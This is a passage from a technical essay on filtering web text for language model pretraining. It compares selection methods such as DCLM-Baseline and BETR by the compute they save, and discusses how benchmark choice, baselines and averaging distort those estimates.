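The shares in the last column are not directly comparable because they are taken from different pools. The stricter version of FineWeb-Edu keeps 9% of the already cleaned FineWeb, but its 1.3 trillion tokens are about 0.5% of the crawl.

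FineWeb also shows how much text recurs from one snapshot to the next. It has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The same paper reports that a single snapshot, processed with similar steps but no quality filter, produced about 200 billion tokens. A hundred snapshots of that size would contain 20 trillion tokens, close to FineWeb's total. But if removing duplicates across snapshots reduces 15 trillion tokens to 3 or 4 trillion, most of the text in the average new snapshot is already in the others.

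### Removing other languages and duplicates first

Most of the discarded tokens are in languages other than English, so a retention rate of 1.6% doesn't mean that 98% of the web is rubbish. Only 28.2% of DCLM-Pool, about 68 trillion tokens, passes the English classifier, and DCLM-Baseline is 5.6% of that.

The English share of Common Crawl is uncertain. In *FLUX*'s extraction test, English made up 20% of the tokens from Resiliparse and 26% of those from Trafilatura. Educating Silicon puts English at 45% of Common Crawl, but that figure may count pages. Many tokenizers need more tokens for text in other languages than for the same content in English, which lowers the English share when it is measured in tokens. By any of these figures, more than half of the crawl is not in English. Developers remove this text because they want an English dataset and test their models mostly in English, but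 they would keep much of it for a multilingual model. Educating Silicon estimates that Common Crawl contains about 18 trillion tokens of non-English text comparable in quality to FineWeb.

Both the pool and the filtered dataset contain duplicates, so a fair comparison is between the distinct text a filter keeps and the distinct text it could have kept. DCLM-Baseline has about 1.0 trillion tokens of distinct text. If exact copies are as common in the pool's English text as among the documents behind CuraWeb, removing them would shrink the pool's 68 trillion English tokens to about 15 trillion. Removing near-copies would reduce the total further. The 4.4 trillion web tokens in Nemotron-CC are roughly what remains of Common Crawl's English text after thorough removal of near-copies and some light filtering.

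| Text available to the filter | Size (trillion tokens) | Share kept in DCLM-Baseline, counting distinct tokens | Reciprocal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of DCLM-Pool | 240 | 0.4% | 240 |
| English text | 68 | 1.5% | 68 |
| English text without exact copies | 15 | 7% | 15 |
| English text without near-copies, lightly filtered | 4.4 | 23% | 4.4 |

These figures are rough because the last two rows combine collections that differ in their years and extraction programs. But the reciprocal bound falls from 240 to about 4 without any change in the selected text. Developers of an English model save compute by removing other languages and copies, but almost every pipeline already does this. A new quality classifier that starts from clean, distinct English text therefore has far less room for improvement than one that starts from the raw crawl.

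The last row also shows how small the supply is. A compute-optimal run at frontier scale needs about 41 trillion tokens, more than nine times the distinct English text in Nemotron-CC. Even with no further filtering, such a run would have to repeat text or add other sources or languages.

The CuraWeb pipeline shows the same shift in document counts. Its cleaning rules and a model that checks writing quality left 23.2 billion documents, which is 13% of the original 184.9 billion but 56% of the 41.4 billion distinct ones.

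### Good pages that filters lose

Some of the remaining loss is due to crude rules. After removing exact copies and blocklisted sites, Li, Zhou and colleagues had 39.1 billion documents, of which conventional cleaning rules would have kept only 12.7 billion. One common rule removes a lot of mathematics because it rejects pages in which fewer than 80% of words contain a letter or, in some versions, pages with too many non-letter characters. The team dropped five rules, loosened three others and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage. The revised rules kept 34.2 billion documents. In a sample, about 90% of the documents they removed deserved removal.

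Su and colleagues measured a similar loss. In 13 snapshots, conventional filters removed 24% of the deduplicated English tokens, including 18% of those that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated high quality. They therefore applied such filters only to pages that their classifiers had rated poorly. The pipeline in *FLUX* instead deletes bad lines and keeps the rest of the page where possible. In a test on English text, it kept 27.2 billion tokens after deduplication, compared with 23.4 billion for standard rules that reject whole documents. Small models trained on the larger set scored slightly higher.

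A page can pass or fail the filters depending on the extraction program, because each program produces a different version of the page's text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes running the DCLM-Baseline pipeline separately on the output of three programs and combining the pages that passed. This increased the number of tokens by up to 71% with no loss of benchmark performance, and it worked better than loosening the classifier's cutoff on one program's output to get a similar amount of text.

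Quality classifiers disagree as well. Su and colleagues used three of them to sort documents into 20 bands of about 5% each, and gave every document the highest of its three ratings. The top band would have held about 5% of the documents if the classifiers had agreed completely, and about 15% if their top bands had not overlapped. It held 12.6% of the tokens. Shares of tokens and documents are not quite comparable, but the figure suggests that most pages in one classifier's top 5% were outside the top 5% of the other two.

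## Measuring what a filter saves in controlled training runs

When two classifiers disagree about which pages are best, the surest way to choose between them is to train models on both selections and compare the results. A controlled measurement of the compute multiplier has five steps:

1. Fix one pool and apply every filter to it.
2. Fix the training recipe, including the model architecture, the tokenizer and the rule for setting the learning rate.
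3. Train models of several sizes on several amounts of text from each selection. Do the same with a random sample of the pool, which serves as the comparison dataset.
4. Fit a curve of score against compute for each dataset.
5. Read the multiplier off the curves. Refit them on random redraws of the runs to see how much the answer varies.

The third step takes a lot of compute, so many studies train only one or two sizes of model and report a difference in scores. That difference shows which filter is better, but not how much compute the better filter saves.

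### DataComp-LM and the comparison of filters

Li and colleagues built the DataComp-LM testbed in 2024 because researchers often compared datasets using models that also differed in architecture, compute or training settings. The testbed fixes the training code and offers five scales, each with a random subset of DCLM-Pool to select from.

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Pool (tokens) |
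|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10^19 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.64 trillion |
| 1B-5x | 1.4 billion | 144 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 8.20 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 7.85 trillion |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 15.7 trillion |

Each pool has about 57 times as many tokens as the training run uses, so a filter can keep as little as 1.8% of the raw text without the run repeating any of it.

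The main score is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments with different datasets and scales. Some of them tested the early steps of the pipeline. At the 1B-1x scale, models trained on Common Crawl's own WET text scored 20.7, compared with 24.1 for text from Resiliparse and 24.5 for text from Trafilatura, after the same cleaning rules. Others compared seven quality filters with the RefinedWeb rules alone:

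| Filter (1B-1x scale) | Score |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb rules only | 27.5 |
| Top 20% of pages by PageRank, a measure of how well linked a page is | 26.1 |
| Removal of documents with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier that uses text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Language model asked whether the document is helpful | 28.6 |
| Text that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Text on which a small language model is confident | 29.2 |
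| Classifier that uses words and word pairs | 30.2 |

Three of the seven filters did worse than no filter, including the one that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The simplest classifier did best, but only with the right positive examples. At the 7B-1x scale, it scored 41.0 when those examples were answers to instructions and popular Reddit explanations, and 35.7 when they were Wikipedia pages. Keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

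Li and colleagues tested the published RefinedWeb dataset at two scales, which allows a rough conversion from scores to compute. Its score rose from 25.1 at 1B-1x to 36.9 at 7B-1x, which takes 24 times the compute. That is about 2.6 points per doubling of compute. At this rate, matching the best classifier's gain of 2.7 points would take about 2 times the compute, and matching the 3.4 points gained by replacing the WET text with Resiliparse's output would take about 2.5 times. Better extraction may therefore save as much compute as a good classifier, although the conversion assumes that scores rise steadily between the two scales.

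Small runs predicted the results of larger ones fairly well. Across ten datasets, scores at 7B-1x had a correlation of 0.885 with scores at 400M-1x and 0.919 with scores at 1B-1x, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Researchers still use the small scales for this reason. For example, *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) uses 400M-1x and 1B-1x to test a method that selects pages by their position in the web's network of links.

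Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, reached a more cautious conclusion after training over 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text. Filtering, deduplication and rewriting changed the exponents of the loss formula as well as its coefficients. Curves with different exponents can cross, so the best dataset in small runs may not be the best in large ones. They therefore recommend comparing whole curves.

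### Why "6.6 times less compute than Llama 3" is not a multiplier

The best-known figure from DataComp-LM, a 6.6-fold reduction in compute, comes from a different kind of comparison. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, and found that it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The reduction is calculated from these parameter and token counts using the formula C = 6ND.

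The two models differed in much more than the selection of web pages. They had different training recipes, and Meta's dataset is private, so outsiders can't tell which pool it came from. Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to their training text, and raised the share of mathematics to 30% in the final phase. They ran that phase twice and averaged the resulting models. Any of these choices could have changed the scores.

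The scores were also only roughly equal. The new model got 57.1 on the main set of tasks and 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 57.6 and 66.2% for Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics, so some of Meta's extra compute may have gone toward improving abilities that count for little in the comparison. Even with identical recipes and scores, the ratio would not measure how much compute filtering saves compared with training on an unfiltered pool, because Meta had filtered its data too.

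### Benchmark-targeted ranking

The fullest controlled measurement of a compute multiplier is in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. It introduces benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, which favours web pages that resemble benchmark questions. The method works as follows:

1. Take a sample of 10 million documents from the pool, less than 0.1% of the total, and compute an embedding for each. Do the same for more than 14,000 questions with answers from the benchmarks' training sets, which are separate from the test questions.
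2. For every benchmark question, rank the sampled documents by similarity to it. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a simple word-based classifier to distinguish the top 10% of the sample from the rest, then run it on the whole pool and keep the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.

Because each document is scored by its best rank, it has to be among the 200 or so closest matches to at least one question to reach the top 10%. When the researchers instead scored documents by their average closeness to all questions, accuracy on ten standard benchmarks fell from 62.2% to 58.2%. A document that closely matches one question seems to be more useful than one that vaguely resembles many. A shortcut, training the classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages, resulted in only 59.7% accuracy. That task is so easy that the classifier got it right 99.5%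 of the time, probably without learning much about which web pages are useful.

To measure the multiplier, the researchers trained 53 models on each of 11 datasets, over 500 in total. The models had between 50 million and 6.6 billion parameters and trained on between 1.1 and 152 billion tokens. Accuracy is difficult to extrapolate directly, because small models often score near chance and then improve suddenly. The researchers therefore fitted it in two stages. The first stage applies the usual loss formula to L_i, a model's loss on the text of the correct answers to benchmark i, in bits per byte. The second stage converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

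accuracy = c₁/(1 + e^(−k(L_i − L₀))) + c₂

The researchers fitted the constants c₁, c₂, k and L₀ separately for each benchmark and dataset. They then averaged the predicted accuracies over the ten benchmarks to get one curve of accuracy against compute for each dataset. To compare two datasets, they divided the range of accuracies into bins, calculated the ratio of compute in each bin that both curves reached, and averaged the ratios. They also repeated the fits on 4,000 random resamples of the models to get confidence intervals for the curves. Because the published multiplier is an average over many scores, it can hide a change in the ratio between small and large compute budgets.

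The researchers did this for two pools. DCLM-RefinedWeb is the part of the crawl that passed the RefinedWeb rules, and Nemotron-CC is the dataset that Su and colleagues built. The multipliers below are relative to each full pool.

| Selection | DCLM-RefinedWeb | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC's own high-quality part | not tested | 1.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline classifier, top 10% | 2.6 | 1.9 |
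| BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks, top 10% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| BETR aimed at the ten test benchmarks, top 10% | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Compared directly with the DCLM-Baseline classifier, BETR had multipliers of 1.8 on the first pool and 2.5 on the second. Dividing BETR's multiplier over the whole pool by its multiplier over the classifier's selection gives the classifier's own multiplier over the pool. This is 4.7/1.8, or about 2.6, for the first pool and 1.9 for Nemotron-CC.

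The "unfiltered" text in this comparison is the part of DCLM-Pool, about a tenth, that survived the earlier cleaning, so the 4.7 leaves out whatever that cleaning saves. The most that filtering can save is at least 4.7 for this pool, these ten benchmarks and budgets of about 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP.

The result for Nemotron-CC is harder to interpret because almost a third of that pool is rewritten text. In single runs at the 7B-1x scale, the whole pool scored 59.5%, its original web pages 55.6% and its rewritten text 60.6%. So a filter could raise the score just by preferring rewritten documents, even if it were no better at choosing between original pages. The multiplier on DCLM-RefinedWeb is better evidence about document selection.

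The models in the comparison may also have been the wrong size. The researchers chose the compute-optimal size for each dataset from the loss on held-out text, and the best ratio was 10 to 12 tokens per parameter whether or not the data were filtered. Ardalani and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of outside texts and found that the best ratio varied by orders of magnitude between datasets. If models trained on unfiltered text need more tokens per parameter to do well on benchmarks, the baseline models were too large for their data and the multiplier is too high. In the earlier example with a reciprocal bound of 10, using the same ratio for both datasets raised the apparent multiplier to 15. The same calculation would turn a true multiplier of about 4 into a measured 4.7.

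### Other selection methods

Some newer filters learn the value of a document from its effect on training. In *DataRater*, a Google DeepMind paper, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to weight each document. Eight language models with 400 million parameters each took a couple of training steps on the weighted documents. The researchers then measured the loss on held-out text and used calculus to trace it back through those steps and find how each weight should change to reduce it. After many repetitions, the small model gave low weights to garbled characters, scanning errors and long lists of numbers.

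They used the rater to filter three pools and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters. The best share to discard was 75% for the Pile (an older mixture of many sources), 50% for C4/noclean (a lightly cleaned web dataset), and only 10% for C4 (the fully cleaned version). At the largest model size, the filter saved up to 46.6% of the compute, a multiplier of about 1.9, after subtracting the compute used to run the rater. On C4, the gains were small and some benchmarks got worse. The small gains are unsurprising, since the reciprocal bound is only 1.1 when a filter keeps 90% of the text.

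The target also differs from BETR's. Calian and colleagues trained the rater to lower the loss on a random sample of the pool, so its training did little to favour any particular kind of question. Their figure of 1.9 is also for a different pool, so comparing it with BETR's does not show that BETR is two and a half times as good. Training the rater took 58.4% as much compute as training one 1-billion-parameter model, but it only has to be done once.

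Another method ranks documents by how they activate the neurons of an existing language model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that this method's average multiplier over six benchmarks ranged from 1.27 to 2.42, depending on which method it was compared with. The multiplier is defined the same way as BETR's.

*FLUX* describes an improvement to the whole pipeline. Its last step keeps a document that passes either the DCLM-Baseline classifier, with a stricter cutoff, or a classifier trained in the same way as BETR's. A model with 3 billion parameters reached the final score of the DCLM pipeline with 8.0 × 10^20 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^21, a multiplier of about 1.5. The classifiers account for only part of this, because the two pipelines also differ in extraction, cleaning and deduplication. In models with 530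 million parameters, the score was 41.2 after extraction, 42.4 after the cleaning rules, 45.5 after deduplication and 48.2 after classification, so deduplication helped about as much as classification.

Both *DataRater* and *FLUX* compare a model partway through training with a finished baseline. This shortcut probably understates the multiplier, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. That improves the final score, and a model stopped early has missed some of the improvement.

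### How comparisons go wrong

A filter looks more efficient when the baseline is weak. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports a much-quoted 7.7-fold saving in training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters needed 23.2 billion tokens of the new dataset to match the score of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset. The company chose RedPajama as a baseline because it has had very little curation. Against a strong set of rewritten documents from Nemotron-CC, the saving fell to 2.7-fold.

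Both figures include the effect of rewriting as well as selection, because BeyondWeb consists of documents that a language model has rewritten, for example as questions and answers. In a smaller experiment, DatologyAI selected 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on them, making two passes over the text. The model's average accuracy was 45.5%. When the second pass used rewritten versions of the same documents, accuracy rose to 49.2%. Both runs used the same selection of web pages, so the gain of 3.7 points came entirely from rewriting. The full BeyondWeb method reached 50.4%.

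Another problem is that the baseline may be overtrained. In *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters did better when trained on 30 billion selected tokens than on the full pool of 300 billion, which the paper describes as a tenfold reduction in compute. But a developer with enough compute for the longer run would not normally spend it on such a small model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could train a model with 3.9 billion parameters on 77 billion tokens, which would be a stronger baseline.

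The result is also surprising because the longer run included the selected tokens. The other 270 billion must have done some harm, perhaps by taking up capacity that a small model could not spare. A similar test with a larger model had the opposite outcome. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% after training on 1.4 trillion tokens from the whole pool, slightly more than the 62.3% it reached after 140 billion tokens selected by BETR. We therefore can't safely assume that a filter that keeps a tenth of the text will generally give a tenfold saving.

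Two training runs on the same dataset score differently if they start from different random parameters or read the documents in a different order. Over ten such runs with BETR's data, the standard deviation was 0.24 points for the average of the ten benchmarks but 1.1 points for MMLU alone. BETR's lead of 1.3 points over the DCLM-Baseline classifier at that scale is well outside this noise. A gap of 0.2 points, like the one between two of the filters in the DataComp-LM table, could easily be luck. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs.

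*AutoData* (2026) is a better example because it used three runs for each of five model sizes and tested the differences statistically. At the middle size, the DCLM classifier's benchmark score was 0.201, with a standard deviation of 0.011. The next larger model scored 0.225, so the standard deviation was almost half the gain from using a bigger model.

A single benchmark can also distort the average. At the 7B-1x scale, the DCLM-Baseline classifier raised average accuracy on BETR's ten benchmarks from 56.0% to 61.0%. About half of this gain came from MMLU, where accuracy rose from 27.4%, close to guessing, to 52.8%. Models typically have to learn the multiple-choice format before their MMLU scores reflect their knowledge. For the scaling curves, the researchers avoided this jump by comparing the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of the letters A to D.

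Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, seems to explain little of the measured gains. When Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline, the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. Removing matches from BETR's data lowered the average score by only 0.2 points. The search described in *FLUX* found just 243 contaminated documents among 62 million. But these checks look for matching sequences of words, so they can miss questions that a language model has rephrased, which is why the BETR researchers did not decontaminate Nemotron-CC.

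A filter can also raise scores by selecting pages suited to the tests, without copying any test questions. BETR and one of the two classifiers in *FLUX* select pages that resemble the training questions of the same benchmarks later used for scoring. Replacing BETR's training questions with the actual test questions made almost no difference, 62.4% against 62.3%, so the advantage comes from the type of question rather than particular answers. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, BETR's multiplier on DCLM-RefinedWeb fell from 4.7 to 3.1. Measured in doublings of compute, about a quarter of the saving depended on choosing pages with the final tests in mind.

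## How the choice of benchmark changes the answer

BETR's multiplier of 4.7 on Nemotron-CC is an average over ten benchmarks, and the saving varies almost sixfold among them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports a multiplier for each benchmark, relative to the unfiltered pool. Each of the three selections below contains the top 10% of the pool's tokens.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DCLM-Baseline classifier | BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | BETR aimed at these ten |
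|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 3.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 3.1 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| SciQ | Science facts | 2.9 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Lambada | Last word of a passage | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
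| HellaSwag | How a description continues | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two things a sentence refers to | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The most compute that filtering the same pool can save therefore depends on the benchmark. A developer who cared only about ARC-Easy could save at least nine tenths of the compute, while the best multiplier in the table for WinoGrande is 1.9, a saving of just under half. A multiplier below 1 means that filtering increased the compute needed. On PIQA, the multipliers for the two BETR selections differ by a factor of more than 20.

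The researchers suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents, as facts often are. General language skill is spread across ordinary text, so filtering helps less. The table supports this only in part, because TriviaQA and WebQuestions test factual knowledge but have lower multipliers than Lambada. Perhaps the answers to trivia questions are scattered over so many pages that no tenth of the pool contains most of them.

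The multipliers differ partly because scores on some benchmarks rise more slowly with additional training data. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, aiming BETR at the ten benchmarks added 3.6 points on HellaSwag and 3.4 on PIQA, but the multipliers were 2.7 and 9.5. Training the same model on ten times as much unfiltered text added 4.6 points on HellaSwag and only 2.7 on PIQA, so PIQA's high multiplier is partly due to how slowly its score rises with more data.

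On the other pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the multipliers reach 17.9 for ARC-Easy and 13.8 for ARC-Challenge. Both exceed 10, the upper bound for a filter that keeps a tenth of the text if the discarded text has no effect. Measurement error is a more likely explanation than the discarded text making the models worse at science, since wrongly sized models and flat learning curves can both distort a multiplier.

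### A different selection for every test

The researchers also aimed BETR at one benchmark at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of each selection from DCLM-RefinedWeb and tested it on all ten benchmarks. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Selection | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 56.1 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
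| Aimed at HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| Aimed at MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| Aimed at TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| Aimed at all ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Selecting data for HellaSwag more than halved the score on TriviaQA. Five of the ten datasets selected for a single benchmark had a lower average score than the unfiltered pool. The dataset selected for the benchmarks jointly had the best average, but it scored lower than the specialised dataset for each benchmark, by 1.6 points on HellaSwag, 4.1 on MMLU and 8.4 on TriviaQA. Averaging the best multipliers measured on each benchmark therefore gives a number that no single dataset can reach.

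In a smaller experiment, *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* reports a worse outcome for joint selection. Six 1.2-billion-parameter models, each trained on BETR's selection for one benchmark and tested on it, averaged 48.8%, compared with 44.9% for a random sample. A single model trained on a mixture of the six selections averaged 44.4%. This mixture was cruder than BETR's own joint ranking because it merged six smaller selections without removing duplicates.

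General quality filters also favour some tests over others. In the same experiment, the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the score on ARC-Challenge from 28.5% to 34.3% but lowered it from 67.1% to 65.9% on XStoryCloze, which tests whether a model can pick the right ending for a short story.

### Scores outside the target set

The BETR paper tested whether selecting data for ten varied benchmarks also helps on most others. It trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb, using the ten core benchmarks and a separate set of 39.

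| Selection | Ten core benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |

The selection that scored highest on the core benchmarks came third on the others (second column), tied with no filtering, so by that measure it saved no compute. Compared with no filtering, it made small gains in four groups of tasks, including reading comprehension and world knowledge, but fell from 22.5 to 20.8 in symbolic problem solving, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles. On Nemotron-CC, the same method again scored below the other two methods on the 39 benchmarks, with 48.5 against 50.6 and 50.4, but well above the unfiltered pool's 45.0.

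Both competing selections had an advantage on the 39 benchmarks. The BETR selection aimed at those benchmarks used all of their available questions, including test questions. The benchmarks also come from the DataComp-LM evaluation suite, and Li and colleagues chose their classifier's positive examples based on scores on part of that suite. The comparison is still a fair warning, because tuned filters usually have a similar advantage on the benchmarks their developers report.

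The three filters share only 19% of the documents they rank in the top 10% of DCLM-RefinedWeb. Independent random selections would share about 1%, so the overlap is well above chance, but the filters don't all select the same text. Overlap is also a poor guide to what a model learns. The DCLM-Baseline classifier and the BETR selection aimed at the 39 benchmarks share 32% of their documents and produce models with almost identical average scores, while the two BETR selections share 47% and produce models with different strengths. The pool probably contains more useful text than one filter's top tenth, since different tenths can be about equally useful.

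### What a quality classifier improves

Developers of a quality classifier usually choose a reference set of good documents, rather than an explicit target benchmark, and assume that the classifier will find similar documents in the pool. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with several reference sets, including OpenOrca (answers to instructions) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich documents). They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens, at different strengths and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results.

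Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, but for most reference sets, the models' loss on the reference set itself fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. With the strictest filters based on OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, this loss was higher than for a model trained on the whole pool. If the filter had worked by finding text like the reference set, stricter filtering should have kept lowering the loss.

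The explanation lies in how a classifier ranks documents. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x)/(p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_pool(x) are the probabilities of the document in the reference set and in the pool. Ranking by s(x) is the same as ranking by the ratio p_ref(x)/p_pool(x). Suppose news reports make up 4% of both collections, while step-by-step explanations make up 2% of the reference set and 0.02% of the pool. News is twice as common in the reference set, but its ratio is 1 and the ratio for explanations is 100. A strict filter keeps the explanations and drops the news, so the model gets worse at predicting a substantial part of the reference set.

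Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, loss on the top tenth fell steadily and loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The high-scoring parts were also closest to ARC-Easy's questions in an embedding space, which explains why accuracy on that benchmark improved. When they used ARC-Easy itself as the reference set, accuracy and loss improved together.

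They then tried a more demanding definition of quality, under which one dataset is better than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second more accurately than a model trained on the second does. Documents randomly shuffled to different degrees mostly followed this pattern, but selections ranked by the classifier did not. They concluded that classifier filtering should be seen only as a way to align training text with benchmarks. No reference set was best on every benchmark.

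Classifiers can also respond to superficial features. The one based on OpenOrca favoured short documents because the answers in OpenOrca are short. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their average scores from three classifiers of educational quality.

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, had already shown that strict filtering can hurt model performance. Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of Common Crawl text, using filters that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. As filtering became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell, with the turning point varying from task to task. A shortage of tokens cannot explain the fall, because every model was trained on the same amount of text.

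Gao attributed the worse results from strict filtering to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The classifier favoured text resembling OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Once the filter discarded more than about 60% of documents, the share of book-like text in the remainder dropped sharply. Gao did not expect the exact thresholds to carry over to other classifiers, and in the DataComp-LM experiments the stricter of two cutoffs worked better.

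### How much of the saving is a fit to the test

These results support an argument that measured ceilings are too high. Researchers try many filters and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. Some of its advantage comes from text that is useful for almost any purpose, and some from text that happens to suit those benchmarks. The measured multiplier includes both gains, but a developer who wants a generally capable model benefits mainly from the first.

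Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, showed that matching word frequencies alone can raise benchmark scores. Their filter keeps the documents whose word frequencies bring the dataset closest to a set of benchmarks, without judging their quality. They targeted seven benchmarks, kept 20% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters. Average accuracy on the seven targets was 2.7 points higher than with a random sample, but on four other benchmarks it was only 0.8 points higher, less than the standard deviation between runs on the random sample. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the gains on the targets as an upper bound that applies when the target is known.

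Copied test questions could produce a similar pattern. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of the mathematics problems in Math-500 appear in common open pretraining datasets. But Kim and colleagues took another dataset, removed the documents that shared passages with the benchmarks, and trained again. Of the original 4.1-point gain, 3.4 points remained, so most of it came from choosing suitable text.

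The best reply to the argument is that selection also works on benchmarks it did not target. When BETR targeted the 39 other benchmarks, its multiplier on the ten core benchmarks still exceeded the DCLM-Baseline classifier's in both pools. In the longer runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, the two methods scored nearly the same on DCLM-RefinedWeb, and BETR led by 66.6 to 65.9 on Nemotron-CC. Core scores changed little when the number of target benchmarks increased from one to five, but rose steadily as it increased from five to 39.

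The researchers also used collections of documents as targets. Targeting code from GitHub lowered the core average from 56.0 to 52.3, and targeting Wikipedia left it almost unchanged at 55.9. Targeting mathematics exercises raised it to 60.4, close to the 60.9 from targeting the 39 benchmarks. This gain may come from matching form, since exercises and benchmarks both consist of questions followed by answers. It can't come from matching subject matter, because the core benchmarks contain little mathematics. If form is the reason, the saving is real for a model that answers questions, but it may not extend to writing a story or following a long argument.

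The multipliers of about 3 for BETR aimed at other benchmarks are therefore better estimates than 4.7 of a general saving. Even that saving does not extend to every benchmark. On both pools, the same selection needed more compute than the unfiltered text to reach a given score on PIQA or HellaSwag.

### Which measures to report and how to average them

Anyone estimating the gain from filtering should report results both on the benchmarks that guided the filter's design and on benchmarks that did not. The second group should cover abilities the first leaves out, such as arithmetic and code. Loss on a fixed, varied collection of text is a useful third measure, especially since Mohri and colleagues found that training on unfiltered text gives lower validation loss than training on filtered text when the model and the training run are large enough.

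The report should also list the multiplier for each benchmark. Developers train one model for many uses, so if they need to match the unfiltered baseline on every test, the lowest multiplier determines how much compute they need. When BETR selects data to target 39 other benchmarks, matching the baseline on PIQA would take about 2.5 times the baseline's compute, even though the average multiplier is 3.0.

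When a single figure is necessary, the geometric mean is the best way to combine multipliers:

(m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a filter has a multiplier of 4 on one benchmark and 0.25 on another. The geometric mean is 1, because the fourfold gain and the fourfold loss cancel. The arithmetic mean is 2.1, which looks like a large gain. It would also be 2.1 if the filtered and unfiltered datasets swapped places, so each would appear about twice as efficient as the other.

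The choice matters for real results. The table below applies both formulas to the ten multipliers for each selection from DCLM-RefinedWeb. The last column gives the published figure, which comes from the average-accuracy curves.

| Selection | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | From average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline classifier | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 4.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
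| BETR aimed at these ten | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

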